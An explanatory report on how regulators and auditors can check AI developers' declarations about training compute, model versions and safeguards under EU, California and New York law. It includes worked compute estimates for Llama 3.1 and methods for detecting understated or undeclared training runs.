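# Detecting gaps between what AI developers declare and what they run: compute, certified models and safety measures

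## What do AI developers declare, and where can a gap open?

AI developers make statements about their models that outsiders cannot easily check. They tell regulators how much computation went into training, customers which model answers their requests, and the public which measures keep the model from doing harm. Each such statement is a declaration, whether required by law or voluntary. A gap is any difference between a declaration and the facts, deliberate or not. A developer can open one by lying, making an arithmetic error, updating a model after describing it, or wording a statement so loosely that readers infer more than the facts support.

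Since August 2025, the European Union has legally required developers of the largest models to make declarations. California has done so since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027.

### An invented model

Alder is an invented developer with revenue of two billion dollars a year. In January its engineers plan the training of an invented model, Kestrel. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful text. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of decimal numbers). Alder budgets 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reports that figure to the European Commission.

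The main run ends in April. Alder then uses another 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and software rewards good answers. This brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 31% above the figure filed in Brussels. The person who filed that figure took "training" to mean the main run, and the team that ran the later stage never saw the filing, so the gap opened without anyone lying.

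In May an outside laboratory tests whether Kestrel will help with biological weapons and finds that it refuses nearly every request. Alder publishes the result in a system card, the report that developers usually release with a new model. Early users then complain that Kestrel also refuses chemistry homework, so Alder's staff fine-tune it, a short further round of training that changes the model's numerical weights. The model that goes on sale in June therefore has the same name as the one the laboratory tested but different weights. It probably still refuses to help with biological weapons, but nobody has checked.

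Customers, too, reach the weights only indirectly, by sending requests to an endpoint, a network address where Alder's servers answer. The deployed system behind the endpoint consists of the weights plus hidden instructions, filters, tools such as web search, settings, and a router that picks a model for each request. At busy hours, Alder's router sends easy questions to a smaller, cheaper model.

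Alder's staff also wrote in the system card that a filter screens all questions about biology. The filter is a safeguard, a measure meant to prevent harm. Other safeguards include refusal training, monitoring, limits on who gets access, and isolation during tests. In August an engineer fixes a delay for business customers by turning off the filter on their endpoint, but no one updates the system card.

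### Who must declare what

The EU AI Act would have required Alder to notify the European Commission about its model. Under the Commission's text of *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. According to the Commission's text of *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will meet it, and must supply the information that demonstrates this. Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before the run ends that they will cross the threshold. The two-week period can therefore start before training does. Alder's January budget was eight times the threshold, so its notice was due within two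 weeks of knowing that the plan would go ahead.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call training compute the best proxy for a model's capabilities available before deployment. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and third parties such as cloud companies may be able to confirm it without seeing trade secrets. The study also notes that the proxy is weaker for newer models, which draw part of their ability from computation used while answering, practice against themselves and text written by other models. The Act refers to the "cumulative amount" of computation but does not settle how much of this to include. Erben and colleagues would count all compute that contributes directly to changing the deployed model's weights,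 with specific exclusions.

European law requires more than notification. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for such models) or national authorities on request. Providers must also describe the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build products on it, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep the documentation or supply the description unless the models carry systemic risk.

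Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 55*, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them with documented adversarial testing, mitigate systemic risks, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity from 2 August 2025. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the AI Office began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026. Outsiders see rather little of what providers file. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require it to include the models' compute figures.

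California set its threshold ten times higher. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general one) trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count expressly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because of that clause, Kestrel is a frontier model in California on its true total, though not on the figure that Alder sent to Brussels. Alder therefore owes the public a set of documents that it may not know about.

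Before or when it releases a model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, forms of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Their transparency reports must also summarise the risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

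SB 53 does not require the developer to state the compute figure in that report, although the figure determines whether the law applies. The developer calculates it privately. In practice, a California developer that publishes a framework admits to having crossed 10²⁶, and one that publishes nothing implies that it has not. An auditor who wants to check whether a developer is really below the threshold has no declared figure to start from.

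Models used only inside a company leave even fewer records. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only Alder's own staff use triggers no transparency report. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the act exempts those reports from the state's public-records law.

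New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and the final version, which adopted California's thresholds, on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act is now Article 44-B of the General Business Law and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

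The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) mainly adds a registration requirement. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts in it change materially. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons. Compute is again missing from the list, although the supervising office may demand further information.

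New York has opened its registration portal, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The same guide advises companies to write a "coverage memorandum" that records their computing assumptions. That memorandum would be more useful to an auditor than the registration. Illinois's SB 315, also effective at the start of 2027, goes further by adding independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

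Developers also make voluntary statements. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed one, the White House Accord. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices.

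System cards also began as voluntary statements, but a California developer may now put its compulsory report inside one. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The ban covers more than the compulsory documents, and as worded, a blog post could breach it.

None of this amounts to a licence for a model. Few frontier models are "certified" in a strict legal sense, so the word can mislead. The Commission's list of models with systemic risk is a classification, closer to a warning than an approval. California's officials do not approve models before release. New York's registration comes closest to a licence, since a large developer may not operate without it, but it identifies the company and includes no finding about how the model behaves. The AI Act does provide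 for certificates, but in its chapter on high-risk AI systems, which is separate from the chapter on general-purpose models. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

In practice, a "certified model" is an exact version of a model about which a regulator, an auditor or the developer itself has issued a finding. Certification in this looser sense does not require government approval. The May version of Kestrel, for example, was certified by the laboratory that tested it.

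### Five causes of a gap

| Cause | Kestrel's case | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Alder's managers know that the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP and file 8 × 10²⁵ anyway | Messages or logs that prove they knew |
| Omission | Alder files the right figure for Kestrel and keeps quiet about a second large model | Records of everything its chips did, or an employee who talks |
| Honest measurement difference | One team counts the main run, another adds the reinforcement learning | The method behind each number |
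| Change after the check | Staff fine-tune the weights after the outside test | A dated fingerprint of the tested version, to compare with the one on sale |
| Wording too vague to test | "Robust filters protect Kestrel against misuse" | Nothing, until Alder says which filters, on which endpoints, against what |

An auditor can seldom tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. If she reconstructs 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP and finds 8 × 10²⁵ in the file, Alder may have cheated or may have misread a definition. The law treats these cases very differently, and California and New York both exempt a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. The worksheet behind the figure therefore matters as much as the figure, because without it the auditor cannot tell a regulator what kind of problem it has.

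If a developer changes a model after the check, the auditor needs different tools. The declaration was true when it was made, so questioning the people who signed it won't reveal the gap. The auditor has to compare versions and perhaps repeat the test. It is unclear whether the developer also owed a new declaration. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accepts that not every modification or fine-tuning creates a new model. Both positions are sensible, since developers adjust their models constantly and a full report for each adjustment would create more paperwork than anyone could handle. But they also allow a model to become somewhat different from its documentation without anyone breaking a rule.

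One cause of a gap can also turn into another. Alder's claim about the biology filter was true in June and became false in August without anyone being dishonest. If a manager learns in September that the filter is off and repeats the claim to a customer in October, the October statement is knowingly false. An auditor therefore needs to establish when people learned of a change as well as when it happened.

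Both state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe the character of the redaction, give the reason for it, and keep the full text for five years. Redaction therefore differs from omission, because someone with the right to request the full text could still read what was removed.

Vagueness is the hardest cause of a gap to fix afterwards, because the developer has said nothing that a test could refute. Lawmakers can reduce it somewhat through the wording of their requirements. California requires a framework that "describes how" a large developer "approaches" a list of subjects, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them. The difference is small but useful if New York's supervisors enforce it.

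A precise, true claim can also mislead. Before OpenAI released its model Astra, the non-profit SecureBio assessed the model's abilities in biology. It would be accurate to say that "independent experts tested the model". But according to SecureBio's own disclosure, cited by NPR, OpenAI had agreed to five business days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. System cards can give little detail on how developers and evaluators reached their results, NPR reports, and no common standard governs their contents.

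### Correct and complete

A developer's declarations are correct if they are true, and complete if they leave out nothing the developer had to declare. Alder could report Kestrel's compute exactly and still have incomplete declarations if it had trained a second model and told no one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its verification scheme on this division between correctness and completeness. The scheme is designed for rival states and for uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, but the same logic applies to companies. To test correctness, an inspector checks that a declared model came from the data, code and compute its developer reported, and then that it has the properties the rules demand, for instance by confirming the results of a weapons-risk test. To test completeness, the inspector checks that known data centres ran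 no large jobs beyond the declared ones, and then that no hidden data centres exist.

The auditor's work gets harder along that sequence. To test whether a declaration is correct, she can start with the declared model, number or logs. To test whether it is complete, she needs an independent estimate of the total, which she can get inside a known data centre. If 10,000 chips ran for 90 days, there are 900,000 chip-days to explain, and if the declared jobs used 700,000, someone must account for the other 200,000. Outside the known data centres she has no total to subtract from, so she would have to show that no undeclared runs took place. This is why both Erben and colleagues and Baker and colleagues are interested in whistleblowers, who may know of a run that appears in no record.

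Checking that a declaration is complete is sometimes easier than checking that it is true. Anyone can check in a minute whether a Californian transparency report contains the seven items, but establishing whether a large developer's risk summary is true might take months. Completeness is harder to check when a developer leaves out a whole model or training run. In the EU, the Commission may designate a model that no one has notified, but only once it "becomes aware" of the model, so it needs another source of information.

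California's legislators seem to have seen the problem. They told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider, among other things, whether someone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. When the threshold is in FLOP and the developer hasn't published the model's compute, verification depends on how well an outsider can estimate it.

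## How can a declared training-compute figure be checked?

An auditor can check a declared compute figure by recalculating it in two ways. One method uses the size of the model and the amount of text it trained on, and the other uses the number of chips and how long they ran. Developers normally have this information because they need it for their own planning and accounts. If the two results differ widely, at least one input is wrong.

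### Counting from the model and from the chips

The calculation from the model is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments into which software splits the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that each token requires. The computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter as it works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change.

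The formula leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the texts. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, the formula should count only the active parameters. If a model has 600 billion parameters but only 40 billion are active for each token, an auditor who counts them all will overestimate its training compute by a factor of 15. With that adjustment, the formula remains standard. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, for example, uses it to estimate the compute behind a dozen models.

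The calculation from the hardware is:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform if it never had to wait for data or for other chips' results. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. According to Erben and colleagues, training a language model typically achieves 20% to 60% utilisation. Peak speed depends on the number format, since a chip handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An auditor who assumes the wrong format will therefore get the peak speed wrong by about a factor of two.

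The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should estimate compute for the AI Act. In the annex, the Commission accepts either calculation, or any other that is accurate enough, and expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission does not ask for a second estimate by the other method.

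### Llama 3.1 405B, worked both ways

Meta has published enough about its model Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to try both calculations. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta states that it trained on "over 15 trillion tokens". Taking 15.6 trillion gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the training budget given in Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Using exactly 15 trillion tokens would give 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

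For the hardware side, Meta's model card, which appears on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. That is 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format that Meta used, so the chips could have performed at most 1.11 × 10²⁶ operations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training. At 40%, the total is:

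(1.11 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware estimate is about 17% higher. Some of the difference probably has innocent causes. The formula based on parameters leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, and when Erben and colleagues included such details, they got 4.06 × 10²⁵. The hardware estimate may also be slightly too high, because chips sit idle when a run breaks down. Meta's engineers counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and reported that effective training time was above 90%. If the published chip-hours include the lost time, and the loss was 10%, the hardware estimate falls to 4.0 × 10²⁵.

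The auditor can also use the hardware formula to work out the utilisation that a declaration implies, by dividing the declared total by what the chips could have done at full speed. For Llama, 3.8 × 10²⁵ divided by 1.11 × 10²⁶ gives 34%, an ordinary value.

### A false declaration just under the threshold

Suppose a dishonest developer trained an identical model and told the European Commission that it took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the 10²⁵ threshold, when the true total was about four times that.

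If the developer also hands over its real chip-hours, the declaration fails, because it implies that the chips ran at 8% of their peak speed for the whole run. That is far below the usual range, and no competent team would use hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars so inefficiently. The auditor doesn't need to know the real utilisation, because 30.84 million H100-hours produce more than 10²⁵ FLOP at any utilisation above 9%.

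The developer can avoid this by falsifying the chip-hours too. At 40% utilisation, 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 6.25 million chip-hours. The developer must also claim 3.7 trillion training tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, so that the calculation from the model gives the same answer.

| | Honest developer | False total, true chip-hours | False total, false chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
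| Declared tokens | 15.6 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| Declared H100-hours | 30.84 million | 30.84 million | 6.25 million |
| Implied utilisation | 34% | 8% | 40% |
| Result of the check | Passes | Fails | Passes |

On paper, the developer in the last column looks better than the honest one, whose estimates differ by 17%. The false declaration can't be detected from the schedule either. With 16,384 chips, the real run would have taken about 78 days and the declared one about 16, which is suspiciously short for a large model, but the developer can claim to have used 3,300 chips for 78 days.

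Checking that the methods agree therefore catches arithmetic mistakes, forgotten training stages and careless lies, but not false figures from someone who has used the formulas to make them consistent. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's figures with one another cannot detect fraudulent reporting, and that direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

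### How much disagreement is too much?

Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could treat a more than tenfold difference between two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. The dishonest developer that reports its true chip-hours would pass this test, because those chip-hours imply 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under five times the 9 × 10²⁴ it declares. If the regulator relied on this test alone, a developer could declare 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run of 9.9 × 10²⁵. Nearly every model between the European and Californian thresholds could avoid the Commission's attention this way.

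The same study gives good reason to be stricter than a factor of five. It compared both methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. It also cites earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some inputs. But all 23 models came from developers willing to publish, so the estimates may differ more for companies that keep worse records or reveal less.

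The tenfold mark makes more sense as part of the system the study proposes, in which developers would report both estimates and the regulator would average them. The main text recommends the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together. For 4.4 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁴, that is 2 × 10²⁵, still over the threshold. To bring the mean below 10²⁵ without changing the chip-hours, the developer would have to report a model-based estimate below 2.3 × 10²⁴, and the two estimates would then differ by a factor of 19. A developer who falsified only one estimate and kept the two within a factor of ten could hide a run of at most about 3.2 × 10²⁵.

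The study's annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the smaller number. This would let the developer pass with a claim of 5.6 × 10²⁴, which would bring the harmonic mean down to the threshold. The two estimates would then differ by a factor of only eight.

The Commission adopted neither. Its guidelines instead require an estimate that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate within 30% of the reported figure. The fourfold understatement is about ten times that margin. But the margin limits how far one honest estimate may be from the truth, and a regulator can't easily use the second method to enforce it. If honest estimates differ between the two methods by a factor of 1.4 on average, a typical developer who correctly followed one method would appear to break the 30% rule under the other.

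Because of the margin, a developer that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ may have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The model is certain to be under the threshold only if the reported figure is below about 7.7 × 10²⁴, so the Commission has a reason to look at the worksheet behind any figure between that and the threshold.

It seems better to start asking questions when the figures disagree by more than a factor of two than to wait for a factor of ten, which would miss most lies that anyone would have a reason to tell. The explanation will sometimes be innocent, such as someone mistakenly using a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters to calculate its compute, but asking takes little effort.

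### Energy records

To catch a developer who lies carefully, an auditor needs at least one number that the developer did not supply. Electricity use is one possibility. The AI Act requires technical documentation to include the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and Erben and colleagues propose using energy to estimate chip-hours, and chip-hours to estimate FLOP.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips in the Llama run would have used up to 21.6 gigawatt-hours over 30.84 million chip-hours. The dishonest developer's 6.25 million hours would account for at most 4.4 gigawatt-hours. Servers, network switches and cooling also use electricity, so a meter at the site would show an even larger surplus. If the auditor can isolate the chips' share of the energy, she can divide it by 700 watts to get the smallest number of chip-hours that could have used it. A declared figure below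 that minimum is understated.

The energy figure has to come from a meter. Meta's model card, as Microsoft reproduces it, gives the chips' peak power capacity, not a measurement of the power they used. The card also lists greenhouse gas emissions, but these were evidently calculated from the chip-hours, since they come to about 290 tonnes per million chip-hours for each of the three Llama 3.1 models. A developer who falsified the chip-hours could calculate matching emissions the same way, so the emissions don't help verify the hours.

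Even an accurate meter reading does not establish how much compute a training run used. Meta's cluster had 24,000 chips, of which the Llama run used up to 16,000, and an electricity bill for the whole building would not separate that run's consumption from the rest. The dishonest developer could say that other projects used the missing 17 gigawatt-hours, and the auditor would then have to ask for records of those projects. Converting energy to FLOP also depends on an assumed utilisation, because power use is a poor guide to how productively the chips worked.

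### Cloud providers' billing data

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep their own records of how many chips each customer used and for how long. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could compare a developer's declaration with those records. If the dishonest developer had rented its 16,384 chips, the invoices would show 30.84 million chip-hours regardless of what it had reported to the Commission, and the cloud company would have little reason to help it lie.

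The regulator could estimate compute from the rental in two ways. The simpler way is to multiply the chips' combined peak speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation. The more precise way is to use what the cloud company can observe of the cluster's activity, such as traffic within and between chips. Both give only an upper bound on the size of a training run, because a customer may also use the chips for failed experiments, a different model or answering users' requests. Separating training from other work requires workload classification, which is a separate field.

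An upper bound on the compute available to a developer is still useful when it is low. If a company owns no chips and never rented enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, its declaration of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is probably sound. When the bound is much higher than the declared figure, the developer has to explain how it used the remaining compute, and inventing a second project is harder than changing one number in a form.

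This check would miss some of the largest developers. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on its own clusters, so no outside company sent it an invoice. A developer can also divide a run among several cloud companies, each of which sees only its own part. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission would need foreign governments' help to compel an answer. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version in which developers ask their cloud company for the records and submit them as proof. This would help honest developers clear themselves, and the regulator might use refusals to decide where to look next.

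### Guessing compute from performance

If nobody will supply records, the regulator can still test the model. As developers increase a language model's size, data and compute, its ability to predict text improves in a fairly regular way, and that ability predicts its scores on standard tests. In principle, someone can therefore infer the compute from the scores. Erben and colleagues think this could be useful for spot checks of models whose declared compute is clearly below the threshold.

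The relationship between training compute and performance can be precise inside one company. Before training its largest model, Meta trained small ones with at most 10²² FLOP, fitted curves to their results and forecast how the large model would perform on a test of science questions. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the forecast was only slightly too low. But Meta's engineers knew their own data and methods and had small models built in almost the same way, while an outsider would have to rely on other companies' models, built with different data and methods.

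Newer training methods make a model's test scores a much worse guide to its training compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4o had scored 48%. An essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, estimates that the extra training behind this gain took less than 10% of GPT-4o's original compute, though it notes that o1's relation to GPT-4o is itself a guess. A regulator estimating compute from o1's score would have assumed a far larger run.

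A high score can therefore support a suspicion that a developer used more compute than it declared, but it can hardly prove it. The developer can always answer that it used better data or methods, and this will often be true. As methods improve, reaching a given score takes less compute, so an auditor who relies on last year's curve of scores against compute will accuse more and more honest developers.

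### What goes into an honest total

The true total depends on which computation developers decide belongs to a model. Their choices can change the total by more than the factor-of-two difference between the methods.

Suppose that Alder, the invented developer, has a smaller model called Merlin, whose main training run takes 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds a fifth as much, the proportion Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, bringing the total to 9.0 × 10²⁴. Alder also uses another model to write some of the training text, which takes a quarter as much compute as the main run, as it did for Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. The total is now 1.09 × 10²⁵, which is over the European threshold.

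Alder also used 1 × 10²⁴ on runs that it abandoned. It trained Merlin partly by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. Training the teacher took 3 × 10²⁵. Adding both brings the total to 4.2 × 10²⁵. Alder could therefore honestly declare 7.5 × 10²⁴ or more than five times as much, depending on the rule for what to count.

Counting reinforcement learning causes the least dispute in principle, because it changes the model's weights directly, but measuring it is harder. The model learns from many attempts that it first has to generate, and a count of the learning step alone would miss that work. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations and learning from it about 10¹¹, so the learning step was only about 0.2% of the total. They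 would count both parts, since the moves were useful mainly for training the program. Other stages of later training use very little compute. They estimate that a common method of teaching a model which answers people prefer took 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for one 405-billion-parameter model, against roughly 4 × 10²⁵ for its original training.

The European Commission's guidelines require developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including samples they discard. If a developer generates 100 texts and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Erben and colleagues would instead exclude the compute for synthetic data that other developers could reuse, because such data resembles text by human authors and an auditor can rarely tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data among the things to count.

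The guidelines exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, which is understandable because nobody can trace every machine-written page on the web. But Alder could then publish the dataset and, without changing the model, bring Merlin's compute figure back below the threshold, from 1.09 × 10²⁵ to 9.0 × 10²⁴.

Distillation affects the compute total most. The guidelines let developers omit the compute used to train the teacher model, even though the student model gets much of its ability from the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

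### Flexible or complete counting

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published guidance on measuring compute in May 2024. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) summarises the guidance as favouring calculations that depend on context, counting only the end-to-end training of the model, and excluding discarded branches and calculations repeated to save memory. Erben and colleagues follow much of this guidance and give three practical reasons. First, engineers may use what they learn from a failed experiment in every later model, so assigning the experiment's compute to any one model is arbitrary. Second, there is no known way to convert a teacher model's compute into its student's ability. Third, detailed tracking costs money, which is hard to justify for small items when the thresholds differ by factors of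 ten.

Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses to make a model, including compute for teacher models, data preparation and discarded versions. They expect that if a rule exempts some activity, developers will move compute there, and the declared total will shrink while the models stay just as capable. They make an exception for open resources from other developers, because nobody can reconstruct how much compute went into them and everyone has access to them. To stop a company from releasing a half-finished model and then treating it as free, they suggest counting anything the same developer published in, say, the previous six months, which would also close Alder's loophole with the dataset.

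| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, with discarded samples | Omit if reusable | Count |
| Training a teacher model | Omit | Omit, but count its work during distillation | Count, unless it was another developer's open model |
| Failed experiments | Omit | Omit | Count |
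| Training only to refuse harmful requests | Count | Count | Omit, with a written justification |

The pattern reverses in the last row. Casper and colleagues would exempt training whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, because they don't want to discourage developers from making models safer. Erben and colleagues reject such exemptions because the same training often also improves a model's abilities.

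Under complete counting, if one teacher model trains ten student models, each student's total includes all of the teacher's compute, so a modest model may be placed in the same class as the most powerful one. Developers also do basic research that serves several later models, and Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will stay ambiguous.

Broad counting, however, has an often overlooked advantage for auditors, because meters and invoices record everything the chips did. The more a rule excludes, the more the auditor must rely on the developer to say which hours were experiments and which were training. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it captures all computation and reveals few secrets. They warn against excluding specific techniques, since hardware records cannot separate them, but they also give their own list of exclusions, which is in tension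 with that warning.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, prompted a dispute about the scope of its reported cost. The company reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, which surprised people who expected a much higher figure.

A rough check gives no reason to think the figure is false. Erben and colleagues give the size of the training cluster as 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. If renting one chip costs $2 an hour, $6 million buys 3 million chip-hours, or about 61 days on the whole cluster. Large training runs usually last two to four months. An H800 is about as fast as an H100 for this kind of arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation the run comes to about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the whole run had used the faster 8-bit format at the same utilisation, the total would double to 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still under the European threshold.

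Casper and colleagues call DeepSeek's cost accounting for V3 myopic. DeepSeek improved V3 by distillation from another of its models, R1, but the reported cost did not include training R1, and DeepSeek did not publish R1's development costs. Casper and colleagues conclude that V3 cost much more than $6 million.

How much more compute the teacher adds depends on how DeepSeek made it. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a close relative of R1, took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's original training. If R1 was built on the same base model as V3, the count already includes most of the teacher's compute and the omission is moderate. A separate base model would have added a whole training run. Either way, the European guidelines would have allowed DeepSeek to leave the teacher's training out of a compute declaration, so a figure can comply with the official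 rules and still mislead most readers about what a model took to build.

Neither formula can detect a gap like this, because scope is not an input. If V3's parameters, tokens and chip-hours all describe the final run, both calculations will agree on the size of that run and leave out the teacher. Invoices would help only if they covered the months in which DeepSeek trained R1.

Casper and colleagues propose a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can keep its compute low by using expensive human-written data, or its costs low by using cheap machine-written data. They also propose an itemised report, open to audit, in which the developer lists each activity, explains its estimates and justifies any omissions. If Alder files only "9 × 10²⁴ FLOP" for Merlin, its declaration looks the same as the dishonest developer's. An itemised report would have separate lines for the main run,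 reinforcement learning, synthetic data, abandoned runs and the teacher. The Commission could then add up the lines its rules require, and compare the sum of all five with the meter and the invoices.

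## How can undeclared training runs and data centres be found?

Even an itemised report covers only the models that a developer chooses to report. To find the others, an auditor needs both completeness checks that Baker and colleagues describe, one for known clusters (groups of linked AI chips under one owner) and one for hidden clusters. A developer who wants to hide a training run will try to get around the easier check, so a strict search of known clusters achieves little if anyone can build another cluster unnoticed.

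### Accounting for the chips in a known cluster

Subtracting the declared jobs from a known cluster's total capacity is called compute accounting.

Suppose Alder runs 20,000 H100 chips in one building for 100 days, a total of 48 million chip-hours. Electricity meters on the servers show that the chips were idle for 3 million of those, which leaves 45 million. Alder declares three uses and claims a number of chip-hours for each, but the auditor calculates how many each job should have needed. She first checks how many operations the job took, for instance by re-running random parts of it on computers she trusts. She then divides that number by the operations an H100 would perform in an hour if a competent team ran it, which is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ (the chip's full speed) multiplied by the utilisation that such a team would achieve.

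| Declared use | Operations | Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Merlin | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 40% | 6.25 million |
| Answering Kestrel's users | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 25% | 20 million |
| Small experiments | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 20% | 10 million |
| Total | | | 36.25 million |

Alder has explained about four-fifths of the active hours, leaving 8.75 million unexplained. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, so Alder could have trained an entire undeclared model above the European threshold in those hours.

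The auditor deliberately assumes high utilisation. If she assumed too little, she would credit the declared jobs with more hours than they used, and Alder could hide a run in the difference. But assuming high utilisation can make an honest operator with inefficient software seem to be hiding something. If Kestrel's servers really ran at 20% utilisation instead of 25%, answering users took 25 million chip-hours and the true remainder is only 3.75 million, 5 million less than the auditor's estimate. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They suggest offering honest operators technical help to reach the efficiency that the auditor assumes.

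Power totals don't remove this uncertainty, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the clock speed, the cooling and the amount of data moving in and out of memory. The auditor can also compare each chip's detailed power pattern with the one its declared job should produce. A cheat might defeat this check by fitting a job into fewer hours while keeping its pattern, and Baker and colleagues list that attack as an open problem.

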